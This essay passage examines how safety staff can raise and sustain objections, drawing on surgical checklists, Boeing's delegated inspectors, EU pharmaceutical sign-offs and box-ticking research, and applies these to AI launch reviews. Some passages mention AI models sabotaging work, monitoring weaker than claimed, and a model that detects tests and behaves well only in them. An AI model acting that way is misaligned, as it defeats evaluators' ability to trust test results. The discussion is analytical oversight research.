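Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of the World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist on safety culture*, surveyed operating-room staff at a Norwegian university hospital before and after the checklist was introduced, and compared them with a control group. They found that the checklist had only a "rather limited impact" on safety culture, meaning the staff's shared attitudes to error and risk, although they had expected it to bring an improvement. Roughly half of those invited answered the second survey, and staff who stayed silent at work may have been less likely to answer.

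In their paper on the randomised trial, which ran at about the same time as this survey, Haugen and colleagues wrote that teams reported being better able to handle complex situations with the checklist. They had also noticed, but not measured, that people were pausing and introducing themselves, and they suggested that behaviour might change first and culture later. A longer study of a national safety programme is consistent with this. Patient Safety Learning's summary, *Impact of the Norwegian National Patient Safety Program* (2021), reports that the programme involved hospital boards and managers as well as operating-room staff, and that use of the checklist coincided with a better safety culture. The study cannot separate the effect of the checklist from that of the rest of the programme.

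The most direct evidence comes from Switzerland. Tschan, Timm-Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling better informed and more confident to speak up*, studied an extra pause in the middle of an operation at three hospitals that already used the WHO checklist. The lead surgeon stops at a natural break and asks everyone to come closer to the table. She explains how the operation is going, what she will do next and what could go wrong, and then invites questions and concerns. The briefing takes 30 to 90 seconds.

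After each of 371 operations, team members rated from 1 to 7 how freely they could have asked a question or raised an issue. With the briefing, the average rose from 5.91 to 6.28 for the technicians who hand over instruments, from 5.75 to 6.09 for anaesthesia staff, and from 5.81 to 6.09 for circulators, who fetch equipment and work away from the table. The gains were modest, and the ratings were already high without the briefing.

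Anaesthesia staff and circulators also felt much better informed about what the surgeon was doing. This matters because people may keep quiet when they are unsure whether they understand the situation. An evaluator at an AI company who has never seen the launch plan may hesitate to raise a problem for the same reason, since her colleagues could say they had already dealt with it.

The ratings did not rise for residents, the doctors training to be surgeons. They had rated themselves above 6 from the start, which left little room for improvement. A trainee whose career depends on the lead surgeon may also be reluctant to admit hesitating, even on a confidential form.

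Anaesthesia staff and circulators found it harder to speak up during difficult operations, and the briefing did not significantly change this. If the same is true of AI launches, staff will find it hardest to object to the models that most need review.

The study by Tschan and colleagues had no control group, and the surgeons had agreed to take part. It measured whether people felt able to speak up, but not how often they raised concerns or whether the surgeon then acted differently. Speaking up gives leverage, in the sense used here, only if the surgeon acts differently as a result. An earlier study linked the briefing to fewer deaths, which is encouraging, but that link does not show that a nurse's objection prevented any deaths.

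### The surgeon has to join in

In the Swiss hospitals, the most powerful person in the room led the pause and asked for objections, so a nurse didn't have to make the surgeon stop and listen. The Chinese observers found that when a nurse led the time out, teams were less likely to complete the items that depended on the surgeon. Surgeons may take a nurse's prompts less seriously, or nurses may end up leading when the surgeon has already shown no interest.

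*Compliance and Effectiveness of WHO Surgical Safety Check list* describes earlier research in which the most common barrier to using the checklist was resistance from individual team members, particularly senior doctors. This resistance often kept teams from using the checklist as its designers had intended. For *The use of the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*, van Zyl, van Wyk and Leech (2023) interviewed nine surgeons and six theatre nurses because the team at their hospital did not cooperate well enough to use the checklist successfully. A checklist that depends on cooperation is least useful to nurses on uncooperative teams, who need the most help.

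At an AI company, the executive who makes the launch decision could open the review by asking each evaluator for their strongest concern. This would take little effort and would show everyone else that the executive wants to hear objections. A company could require the question by policy, but the executive might still ask it in a way that discourages answers.

### The right to stop a procedure in Michigan

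Intensive care units in Michigan gave nurses a limited right to stop a doctor, which the WHO checklist did not do. Patients in intensive care often have a catheter, a thin tube, in a large vein, and bacteria can enter the blood through it. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) studied a programme to prevent these infections, which asked staff to follow five practices, including washing their hands and covering the patient with a sterile drape. If a doctor skipped one, a nurse could stop the insertion, except in an emergency.

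This is close to a veto, but on a narrow question. The nurse only had to judge whether the doctor had washed his hands, not whether the patient needed a catheter. Both of them could see whether he had, and stopping delayed the procedure by a few minutes. Murati had a similar advantage at OpenAI when she checked whether the lawyers had really granted an exemption.

The programme covered 103 intensive care units, according to *An intervention to decrease catheter-related bloodstream infections in the ICU* (AHRQ PSNet, 2011), a page from a US health research agency. The agency's summary, *Hand washing, barrier protection, and other procedures can reduce catheter-related bloodstream infections*, reports that the typical unit had 2.7 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use before the programme and none three months after it began. The average, which a few units with high rates can pull up, fell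 from 7.7 to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. AHRQ PSNet reports that a follow-up study found the lower rates lasted.

Nobody knows how much of this was due to the nurses' right to stop a doctor, because the programme had many parts and no randomised control group. Pronovost himself told American Medical News (2007) that the greater attention to infections, rather than the specific measures, might have been responsible.

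The sociologist Mary Dixon-Woods and her colleagues argued in *Explaining Michigan* (2011) that the checklist was only one of several things that mattered. Hospitals felt pressure from one another to join and conform, staff came to see the infections as a problem they could solve together, and each unit had to face its own infection figures. On this account, a nurse who stopped a doctor had the support of a wider movement, and another hospital could not get that support by copying the checklist.

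England then ran its own version, called Matching Michigan. Infections fell sharply there too, but the decline began before units were trained, and the training did not speed it up. English hospitals had been under government pressure to reduce infections for years, so many may have already made the easiest improvements. The English result doesn't prove that the programme failed, but it shows why a new procedure shouldn't be credited with an improvement that began without it.

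### From the operating table to a launch meeting

A scripted pause can bring out a fact that someone has missed, but it does little to settle a conflict over what a company should value. Everyone in an operating room wants the patient to survive, so a surgeon who dislikes a nurse's interruption will still be grateful within seconds if she has noticed that he is about to operate on the wrong leg or that a sponge is missing. A product manager who hears from safety staff that a model is too deceptive may understand the concern and still want to launch, because he has a revenue target and they do not.

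Being wrong also has larger consequences at an AI company. A nurse who stops an operation for a minute without good reason wastes only that minute. An evaluator who asks for another month of tests could cost her company millions of dollars, and her colleagues will remember that. Surgeons probably tolerate the pause partly because it is so short, so AI companies should expect much more resistance to a pause that delays a launch.

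Surgeons also learn quickly how their patients fared. The studies counted complications within 30 days, and a hospital performs thousands of operations a year. An AI model may cause harm long after launch, to people who never used it, and the company may not be able to trace the harm back to a decision. More than 200,000 operations in Ontario left room for doubt about the checklist's effect. Even if researchers could study all 12 of the OpenAI launches for which David Robinson led the safety reports, they would learn almost nothing about whether a new review procedure had prevented rare accidents.

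The idea of a set turn to speak transfers better to AI companies. If every launch meeting includes a moment when each evaluator states her remaining concerns, raising one does not make her seem difficult. The written dissent in OpenAI's guidelines for training runs works on the same principle. Like the fairness checklists that responsible-AI staff described, it depends on someone with enough knowledge and authority to follow up on the concerns raised.

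The gap between recorded and observed use also applies to AI companies. It may be wider there, because launch reviews happen in private meetings and internal messages, while an outsider can stand in an operating room and watch a time out. A regulator that asks an AI company only whether it completed its review will probably get an answer like Ontario's 98%. It would learn more by having an inspector sit in on some reviews unannounced. It could also ask evaluators, in confidence, the question Tschan and colleagues asked operating-room staff, and pay special attention to the answers after the most contested launches.

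## Protecting the person who signs

A nurse who speaks up during a surgical time-out still depends on the surgeon to act on what she says. Some employees of aircraft and medicine makers have more power, because the law stops their employer from delivering an aircraft or selling a batch of tablets until one of them has signed for it. But their employer also pays them, and it loses money for as long as they refuse to sign.

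### Boeing employees who sign for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States, but it lets large manufacturers do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing has had this permission since 2009. More than 1,000 Boeing employees have delegated powers, according to the Section 103 Expert Panel's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, which Congress ordered and the panel finished in February 2024. These employees, called unit members, approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft. A unit member may also have an ordinary Boeing engineering job, but while she does delegated work she is legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it.

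After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, Congress investigated how Boeing and the FAA had certified the plane. A whistleblower gave investigators the results of a Boeing survey from November 2016, at the height of the certification work. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, more than 520 unit members took part, and 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure, 80% of them more than once. They mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of having two roles. Boeing's chief executive emphasised that 97% understood how to report pressure, but knowing how is little help to someone who is afraid to report it.

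The survey does not show how often anyone gave in, but the committee described one case in which a unit member could have refused and did not. In August 2017 Boeing recorded that a cockpit alert was not working on most MAX aircraft. The alert should have told pilots when the two sensors that measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air disagreed. A unit member accepted Boeing's plan to delay the repair until 2020. Boeing maintained that the fault did not make the aircraft less safe, and FAA safety rules did not require such an alert. But the alert was part of the design the FAA had approved, so every MAX had to have a working one. This could have happened without any threat, because a person who shares a schedule with the design engineers may come to find a three-year delay reasonable.

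In August the FAA (2020) proposed penalties of $1.25 million, alleging that Boeing managers in South Carolina had put undue pressure on other unit members or interfered with their work. It found that these members had still made sure the aircraft were safe before issuing certificates.

### The ban on interference

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which makes it illegal for supervisors at makers of large passenger aircraft to interfere with a unit member's delegated work. The ban covers harassment, threats, and conflicting duties. The Act also requires the FAA to approve new unit members individually, so Boeing can no longer choose them alone.

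The Act forbids only statements and behaviour that are "blatant or egregious", and much of the pressure is neither. In 2021 the FAA interviewed 32 of Boeing's roughly 1,400 delegated staff. They said pressure was not necessarily overt and could come from engineers trying to stay on schedule, according to Fox Business' *FAA to review Boeing employee reports of pressure over safety issues*. One said, "I feel undue pressure but I stand up to it." About a third described conditions that did not support their independence. That is about 11 people, too few to tell whether conditions had improved since 2016.

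The Tico Times (2021) reported that some interviewees also described managers "shopping" for a cooperative inspector. Shopping can defeat a sign-off even if most inspectors are strict. If each inspector has an 80% chance of refusing a faulty aircraft and managers have to accept the first answer, one faulty aircraft in five gets through. If managers can try five inspectors who judge independently, about two in three get through. A refusal therefore has to stand until someone has fixed the fault or resolved the disagreement openly.

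Enforcement was slow. The FAA did not issue detailed instructions for reporting interference until September 2022. Two years later the DOT Office of Inspector General (2024), the transport department's internal watchdog, found that the FAA had closed only 14 of 34 reported allegations of undue pressure, after an average of 335 days. The other 20 had been under review for more than 454 days on average. Boeing added to the delay by leaving out details the FAA needed. A unit member who reports her manager may therefore have to work with him for another year before she learns what the FAA concluded.

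### Independence on the organisation chart

In 2021 Boeing also separated the management of the delegated unit from the design engineers and business units, and in 2022 it gave unit members an ombudsperson. The Section 103 Expert Panel concluded that the reorganisation had reduced but not removed the opportunities for retaliation, particularly in decisions about salaries and whom to furlough first.

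An engineer's company supervisor, who had authority over her pay and career, still took part in the annual audit of her delegated work. Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and kept reporting to the old ones. Some unit members said that after they raised concerns, their leaders treated them differently or gave them assignments they had not asked for. Many employees did not trust Boeing's reporting system to keep them anonymous and preferred to tell their managers, which works when the manager is not the source of the pressure.

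The panel based these findings on more than 250 interviews, seven surveys and over 4,000 pages of documents. It did not estimate how many unit members had suffered retaliation. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. The panel asked Boeing for figures showing whether the new protections worked, but Boeing did not provide any. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

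Executives had only a modest financial reason to protect unit members. The panel calculated that product safety accounted for about 4% of executives' annual bonus award in 2022.

### Boeing in 2025 and 2026

The FAA (2025) proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one case, a Boeing employee pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had determined that the aircraft did not comply with the standards. Congress had banned such interference about three years earlier. The proposed fines, which also covered hundreds of quality violations, were far less than the price of one aircraft.

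Taking the signature away from Boeing worked better in one respect, because the FAA made the company book inspections in advance. Boeing had been able to present an aircraft to its own inspectors at any time, even if they were busy. The FAA began issuing the final airworthiness certificate itself for every 737 MAX in 2019 and for every 787 in 2022. FAA managers told the DOT Office of Inspector General that unit members were most likely to face pressure at this last inspection, because Boeing could deliver the aircraft straight afterwards.

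In August 2023 FAA officials nevertheless asked to return the task to Boeing, although they had no written criteria for returning it. The watchdog calculated that the average number of problems found per 737 inspection had risen by nearly three since December 2020. Senior officials had not yet approved the request when a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024.

The FAA took more care the next time. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks, and their quality findings over eight months were comparable, according to the FAA (2026). Boeing got the task back for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft on 20 July 2026. The result is encouraging, because Boeing's inspectors would probably have recorded fewer problems than the FAA did if they had been approving aircraft without proper checks. But everyone knew that the FAA was comparing the two, and managers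 may behave differently once the comparison ends.

There is no recent public figure to compare with the 39% from 2016. Boeing has surveyed its unit members since then, but Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce* reports that the company did not release the full results. In a May 2024 survey of Boeing employees more generally, only 47% agreed that schedule pressure did not cause their team to lower its standards (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2024).

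### The Qualified Person and the quality unit

In the European Union, a medicine maker cannot sell a batch until a Qualified Person has certified it. Under the EU's medicines directive of 2001, every manufacturer must have at least one available at all times. She normally needs a four-year degree in pharmacy, medicine, chemistry, biology or a related subject, and two years' experience of testing medicines at a licensed manufacturer. For each batch, she confirms that the company made and checked it as the law and the regulator's approval of that medicine require. She records this in a register that inspectors can read.

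If she refuses to sign, executives can order more tests, but they cannot lawfully release the batch without a certificate. She is also personally accountable. National authorities can suspend her when disciplinary proceedings begin, and some countries can prosecute her for a wrongful certificate. A manager who asks her to sign improperly is therefore asking her to risk her career.

The directive does not prohibit a company from dismissing a Qualified Person for refusing to certify a batch, whereas EU data protection law prohibits companies from dismissing a data protection officer for doing her job. A Qualified Person's protection comes more from the difficulty of replacing her. A company that dismisses its only one cannot sell anything until it finds another, who will face the same doubtful batch and the same personal risk. A company that employs several can more easily do without one.

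American rules give the job to a department. Every drug manufacturer must have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging and finished drugs. Its staff need suitable education, training or experience, but no particular degree. The most distinctive liability falls on executives. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Park* (1975), an executive who had the power to prevent a violation can be guilty of a crime even if she did not know about it. Ignorance protects her much less than it protects an executive who certifies accounts under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, so she has more reason to want the quality unit to tell her about faults.

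A legal right to reject a drug does not protect an employee who recommends halting shipments. In 2002 GlaxoSmithKline sent Cheryl Eckard, a quality assurance manager, to a troubled factory in Puerto Rico. She recommended that it stop shipping products, and the company ended her employment the following year. She gave her evidence to the US authorities, and in 2010 the company agreed to pay $750 million to settle criminal and civil claims over the factory.

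There is very little evidence on whether either system prevents harm, so the case for these roles rests mainly on the incentives they create. Every EU manufacturer needs a Qualified Person, which leaves researchers with no comparison group. Recalls reveal some bad batches that were approved, but companies seldom publicise rejected ones. American inspectors regularly find quality units that do not follow their own written procedures, which suggests that some have authority they do not use.

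### What makes a refusal hold

The aircraft and medicine rules suggest six protections for an employee who has to sign.

| Protection | Boeing unit member | EU Qualified Person | US quality unit | AI safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined standard | Approved design and FAA rules | Approved product and manufacturing rules | Written specifications | Mostly tests and thresholds the company chooses |
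| Reporting line outside the business | Separate unit, but ordinary supervisors kept some influence | Company decides | Company decides, within limits | Company decides; inside research at OpenAI |
| Protection from dismissal | Federal ban on interference | None in the medicines directive | None in the manufacturing rules | Whistleblower clauses in some AI laws |
| Personal liability | Prosecution for knowingly false records | Suspension, and prosecution in some countries | Falls mainly on executives | None specific to a safety sign-off |
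| Time and staff | Sufficient staff, but inspections could come without notice | One person always available | Adequate laboratories | Company decides |
| Outside reader | FAA | National inspectors | Federal inspectors | Invited assessors and some regulators |

A defined standard is probably the most important protection, because the others depend on it. The unit member who refused to sign for the 737 MAX could name what was wrong with it, so the FAA could recognise the manager's request as improper. An AI evaluator seldom has such a standard to cite, so if a manager argues with her refusal, an outsider would struggle to tell disagreement from pressure.

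Moving her to a separate department helps less if her old boss still influences her pay. An AI company that wants an independent head of safety could let the board set her salary and approve her dismissal, much as audit committees control the outside auditor. A ban on retaliation also has to be enforced quickly, because an AI company may release several models if an investigation takes 335 days.

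Personal liability is harder to carry over to AI, because an evaluator cannot check a model against a specification the way a Qualified Person checks a batch of medicine. As with executives' certificates, it would make more sense to hold signers liable for giving a false account of the tests than for misjudging the risk. Competent people might not take the job if they could be prosecuted whenever a model they had approved caused harm.

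AI companies could easily copy the FAA's appointment rule. A product team would book its review in advance and lose its slot if it delivered the finished model late. Such a rule could have helped GPT-4o's evaluators.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

An outside reader can partly make up for a vague standard by judging whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion. Anthropic tried this in October 2025 as practice for future obligations under its scaling policy. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that Anthropic's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by its own employees Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger and the other by METR.

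For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. A reviewer with both can tell whether the company has removed something important. In its March review of the later Claude Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) also promised to publish an updated opinion if changes in Anthropic's revised public version materially affected its views. That promise makes it riskier for a manager to soften an evaluator's wording after the reviewer has finished.

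METR published the most critical of these reviews on 20 October 2026. Anthropic had claimed in its August risk report that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

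Anthropic's finding therefore gives little more assurance than a pass from a weak review. METR's reason for agreeing will also not hold for long, because Anthropic is trying to make its models more capable. An internal evaluator who wants better tests before the next launch can now cite an outside opinion that the current ones are inadequate.

METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An employee who thought the same could not have published those examples, but METR could at least tell the public that they had lowered its opinion of the monitoring.

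However, METR had no power to hold back a model, and it published its review about three months after the date the claim applied to. It also needs the company's permission to see confidential material, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with the company. The October review is decent evidence that METR did not let this silence it. Reviewing several companies at once may also help, because a company that withdraws will stand out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise.

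### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's programme of November 2026 would place outside researchers inside the company. An embedded assessor can hear about an odd result informally, weeks before anyone decides whether to put it in a report. But she needs the "employee level" access that Altman promised, and NPR reported that the pilot looked much more restrictive.

She also needs a way to settle disputes. OpenAI controls the computers, so if it refuses her access to a log or a model, the refusal stands unless she can appeal to somebody outside management, such as the board's safety committee. Even without an appeal, a written record of each refusal would help, because she could report that she had been unable to check a claim.

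Publication terms determine whether anyone else learns of the disagreement. In an earlier account of its outside testing, OpenAI described the confidentiality and publication terms it gives assessors, and presented their work as protection against "self-confirmation". Companies have good reason to keep some findings secret, such as instructions for a cyberattack. But if OpenAI could veto an assessor's overall conclusion, executives would have little to fear from an unfavourable one. A fairer rule would let the company remove dangerous details and let the assessor say, as METR does, whether the removals affected the report's conclusions.

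### Whether outsiders strengthen staff or replace them

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body founded by AI developers, describes outside assessments as a complement to internal teams. That is plausible, because internal evaluators know which results nobody followed up, and outsiders can criticise the company without risking a promotion. But the forum also lets developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deeply they should look, so a company could invite them mainly where it expects favourable results.

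Outsiders can also undercut the staff they are supposed to support. FAA employees told the Section 103 Expert Panel that, in some cases, FAA managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the unit members and the FAA's own oversight team, without consulting either. Similarly, a product manager at an AI company could use a favourable outside report to counter an evaluator's objection.

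FAA staff also sometimes asked unit members for information beyond their delegated work. An embedded assessor at an AI company would be tempted to do the same with friendly evaluators. If product engineers saw those evaluators as informants, the engineers might stop telling them about problems, and both the evaluators and the assessor would know less.

A company that pays for outside assessment may decide that it needs fewer internal evaluators, as Meta did with its risk staff after automating reviews. The FAA replaced Boeing's inspectors at the final inspection for several years, but one reason it gave for handing the task back was that its own inspectors could then spend more time looking for faults earlier in production. Outsiders can take over a single checkpoint fairly easily, but they would struggle to follow every decision during months of training. They would help internal staff most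 if evaluators could send them written objections without a manager's approval, and if a favourable outside opinion could not override an internal refusal.

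## How required procedures become box-ticking

A safety employee can have a protected job, a separate department and an outside reader, and still spend most of her week filling in forms. Critics of mandated procedures worry about this, and some think a mandate can leave safety staff weaker than before.

Suppose an evaluator spends 30 hours a week looking for faults in AI models. A new law requires a long report on every launch, and writing it takes 20 of those hours. She now finds fewer faults, so she has less evidence to support her arguments. Before the law, she could tell executives that nobody had checked a model properly, and they would have had to launch it knowing that. Now they can point to a signed assessment, even if the model still hasn't been checked properly. Her colleagues now ask her when the report will be ready instead of what she thinks of the model.

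In this example, the law has taken up the evaluator's time and protected executives from blame. She is box-ticking, which means going through the steps of a procedure without the work or judgement it is meant to produce.

### Why organisations go through the motions

Sociologists use the word decoupling for a gap between an organisation's formal rules and what it does, or between what it does and the result it wants. They have offered several explanations for it.

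John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations often adopt departments, job titles and procedures because outsiders expect them to. This brings in trust and money even if it does nothing for the work. If the new structure gets in the way of the work, people carry on as before and avoid checking too closely whether they are following it. An AI company might set up a safety board to meet outsiders' expectations, and its engineers could keep to the same launch schedule even if the board's members were entirely sincere.

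Lauren Edelman studied how employers and courts responded to American civil rights law, which banned discrimination but left unclear what an employer had to do to comply. Employers wrote policies and opened equal-opportunity offices, and judges came to treat these as signs of fair treatment. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly noted in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006) that courts often accepted such programmes as good-faith efforts, although nobody had hard evidence that they worked. A judge deciding whether an AI company took reasonable care might similarly look at what other AI companies do, and find procedures that the companies had designed themselves. An evaluator who thought those procedures inadequate would then be arguing against the accepted standard.

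Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often check an organisation's control systems and records instead of the work itself, which is harder to inspect. Organisations then put effort into being easy to audit. An auditor at an AI company could confirm that the right people had signed the right report by the right date without learning anything about the model.

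Staff can also follow a procedure conscientiously and achieve very little. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that researchers usually looked for organisations that ignored their own policies and so missed those that followed policies with little connection to their goals. For example, evaluators might honestly run every required test on a model that detects the tests and behaves well in them. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024), a paper on corporate social responsibility, similarly urged researchers to study how companies' activities affect society and the environment, as well as whether the activities are carried out.

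These explanations call for different remedies. An inspector can make staff follow a good policy they are ignoring, but if the policy requires useless tests, stricter inspection makes matters worse because staff will spend even more time on them. Someone has to change the tests, and a very detailed law may prevent that.

A review can become empty without anyone planning it. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with insiders and outsiders. They found that companies under identical pressure decoupled practice from policy in different ways and for different reasons. Some managers deliberately faked compliance, which they could do because outsiders knew less than they did. Others muddled through because outsiders made conflicting demands. Both conditions apply to AI companies, which know much more about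 their models than regulators do and face demands for both caution and speed.

### Six routes to an empty review

A company that wants fewer reviews can narrow the definition of what needs one. If its policy covers every "new model", a product team can call its launch an update. An outsider could list the company's launches, how much each improved on public benchmarks, and which had a full assessment. If a "minor update" without a full assessment improves scores as much as an earlier launch that had one, the definition has probably narrowed.

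Reviews can also become box-ticking when a company keeps all of them but overloads the reviewers. Someone with 1,600 working hours a year can spend 40 hours on each of 40 cases, but only four hours on each of 400. A regulator could check for this by asking how many reviews and reviewers there are. Other outsiders can compare successive published reports, because overworked reviewers copy from the previous one, sometimes including details that no longer apply.

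Timing can weaken a review as much as workload can, as GPT-4o's evaluators found. Once customers know the launch date, fixing any fault that needs more than the remaining days means publicly postponing the launch, so staff may report only the faults that engineers can fix in time. The useful dates to compare are the day evaluators received the final version and the day the company committed to a launch date. Outside testers can help by saying how long they had the model. If that period gets shorter from one launch to the next while the list of required tests gets longer, the reviews are probably becoming less thorough.

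Staff can also choose tests that no model is likely to fail, because a model that passes a weak test gets the same sign-off as one that passes a strong test. If 20 models in a row pass, they may all be safe, or the test may be unable to detect faults. An outside assessor could find out which by giving reviewers ten models with known faults, mixed with sound ones. If the reviewers catch only two of the ten, their approval is very weak evidence that a model is safe. An outsider without that access can still check whether a company dropped a test soon after one of its models nearly failed it.

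Automation can leave an assessment with no human writer or reader. At Meta, a questionnaire that gives instant decisions replaced human reviewers for routine cases. At an AI company, a model could draft the assessment and then summarise it for the executive who signs it, so that nobody reads the whole document. If the executive approves a long report within minutes of receiving it, that would suggest this is happening. An inspector could also ask the executive to explain the main risk without looking at the report.

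A company can also move its experts from investigating models to documenting them. This may look like growth from outside, because the department hires more people. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had this effect on many internal audit departments. Job advertisements offer a clue, since a company that no longer wants people who can break its models will advertise mainly for people who can write about compliance. A better sign is how many of the faults in its reports were found outside the required tests. If that number falls to zero over several launches, staff have probably stopped looking for problems the tests don't cover.

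Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. A company may drop a test because a better one has replaced it, and a review may be shorter because the tools are faster. Companies may also learn to avoid showing these signs once they know what outsiders are looking for. Still, the signs are more informative than an organisation's own assurances, such as Ontario's checklist figures or the clean control reports of companies that later had to correct their accounts.

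### Mandated plans and toxic pollution

Some rules that require only paperwork have still changed what companies do. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) examines American state laws on toxic chemicals. These laws made each factory study its own production and write a plan for reducing pollution, much as an AI company writes its own safety framework. Conventional rules instead tell a factory what equipment to use or how much pollution it may release.

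Fourteen states had adopted such laws. Bennear studied about 31,000 manufacturing plants and found that toxic chemical releases fell more at those required to plan than at the others. We would not expect this difference if every plan had been a mere formality.

Planning may have worked because pollution is often wasted material. An engineer who has to trace a solvent may find that the factory is losing chemicals it paid for, and fixing the leak saves money. A safety assessment of an AI model is less likely to pay for itself. It usually leads to more testing, tighter safeguards or a delay, though these can still be worthwhile if they prevent an expensive accident.

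In *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, Bui and Kapon (2011) studied a broader set of state programmes to prevent pollution. These offered advice, training, grants and awards, and some states also charged filing fees or penalised factories for failing to report. None of the programmes legally required a factory to pollute less. Bui and Kapon followed nearly 6,500 factories from 1988 to 2003 and estimated the programmes' effect using differences in when states started them. On average, the programmes reduced a factory's annual toxic releases by 11% to 15%.

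The fees and penalties changed releases only of chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. The same is likely in AI, where a penalty for poor reporting would improve security logs more than tests of deception. Technical advice, by contrast, reduced releases only of substances that conventional rules did not already cover, perhaps because factories had already made the obvious improvements for the covered ones.

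Bui and Kapon also found that pollution-prevention information spread through industries, even to factories in states without a programme. AI companies could benefit similarly if one company's required assessment taught others how to find a fault. But they would have to publish enough detail for others to use, and competition gives them a reason not to.

Both studies measured pollution using figures the factories reported themselves. An earlier paper on the same programmes, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, pointed out that better monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators could verify the reports. A factory might pollute less because someone is watching, or it might stop hiding pollution and so appear to pollute more. Likewise, an AI company that reports more incidents after a new law could be reporting more honestly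 without having become more dangerous.

Researchers have also disagreed about other environmental programmes. Some found that making factories disclose their toxic releases reduced pollution, while others found little or no effect. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) described claims about the strengths of different kinds of regulation as "too often anecdotal" and said systematic research was lacking. The pollution studies are good evidence that a planning rule can have effects, but weaker evidence that one would work in another industry.

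### Promises to self-police

A mandate's effect also depends on the company subject to it. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities that had promised to look for and report their own environmental violations. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions.

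One explanation for why both surveillance and the absence of a threat helped is that a manager who volunteers for self-policing believes in it, and regular inspections then stop her colleagues from neglecting it. A manager who promises it to avoid a penalty only needs to look cooperative until the danger passes. Facilities that regulators had threatened may also have been in more trouble to begin with, so the threat itself may not have made their promises emptier.

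Facilities with a poor record of compliance were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could draw on companies' own wish to do the right thing, but could not replace enforcement. If AI companies are required to assess themselves, the badly run ones that most need reform may likewise be the least likely to carry it out. A regulator could respond by inspecting a company's assessments more often after it breaks a rule.

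### Responsibility and training

Employers' diversity programmes allow a closer comparison of procedures that look equally serious on paper. Kalev and colleagues combined annual federal data on 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002 with a survey of when each workplace adopted any of seven kinds of programme. They compared each workplace with itself over time and adjusted for changes that affected all workplaces in a given year. The table shows the average change in the odds that a manager belonged to each group after an employer adopted a programme.

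| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | No clear change | +4% |
| Mentoring | No clear change | +24% | No clear change |
| Networking | +8% | No clear change | −9% |
| Diversity evaluations of managers | +6% | No clear change | −8% |
| Diversity training | No clear change | −7% | No clear change |

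Only committees and full-time staff helped all three groups. Kalev and colleagues argued that managers busy with production and financial targets neglect other goals unless someone has the job of pursuing them. A company that only trains its managers asks them to behave differently but puts nobody in charge of the result. But by 2002, 39% of the workplaces had adopted training, while fewer than 20% had a committee and 11% had full-time staff. The less effective procedure was more popular, as we would expect from Meyer and Rowan's account.

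Even the best programmes made only a small difference in absolute terms. Where employers set up committees, the share of managers who were black women rose from 1.4% to 1.8%, or four more in every thousand managers. The data counted junior managers together with executives, so the results do not show that anyone became an executive.

The employers chose when to adopt most of these programmes. A new chief executive might set up a committee and promote more women in the same year, which would make the committee look more effective than it was. Kalev and colleagues tested for events in the preceding two or three years that could explain both changes, and repeated the analysis using only employers that eventually adopted each programme. The results were similar. These checks make it less likely that such coincidences explain the results, but they would not catch every change of leadership.

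The results for government contractors are more relevant to mandates. Federal contractors had to write an affirmative action plan and give a named person the authority and resources to carry it out. Signing a contract did not by itself increase the share of managers from any of the three groups. After a federal compliance review, which about a third of contractors faced, the odds of a manager being a white woman or a black man each rose by about 8%. The difference suggests that the prospect of an official visit mattered more than the duty alone, although companies may have improved before bidding for contracts, which would hide some of the mandate's effect.

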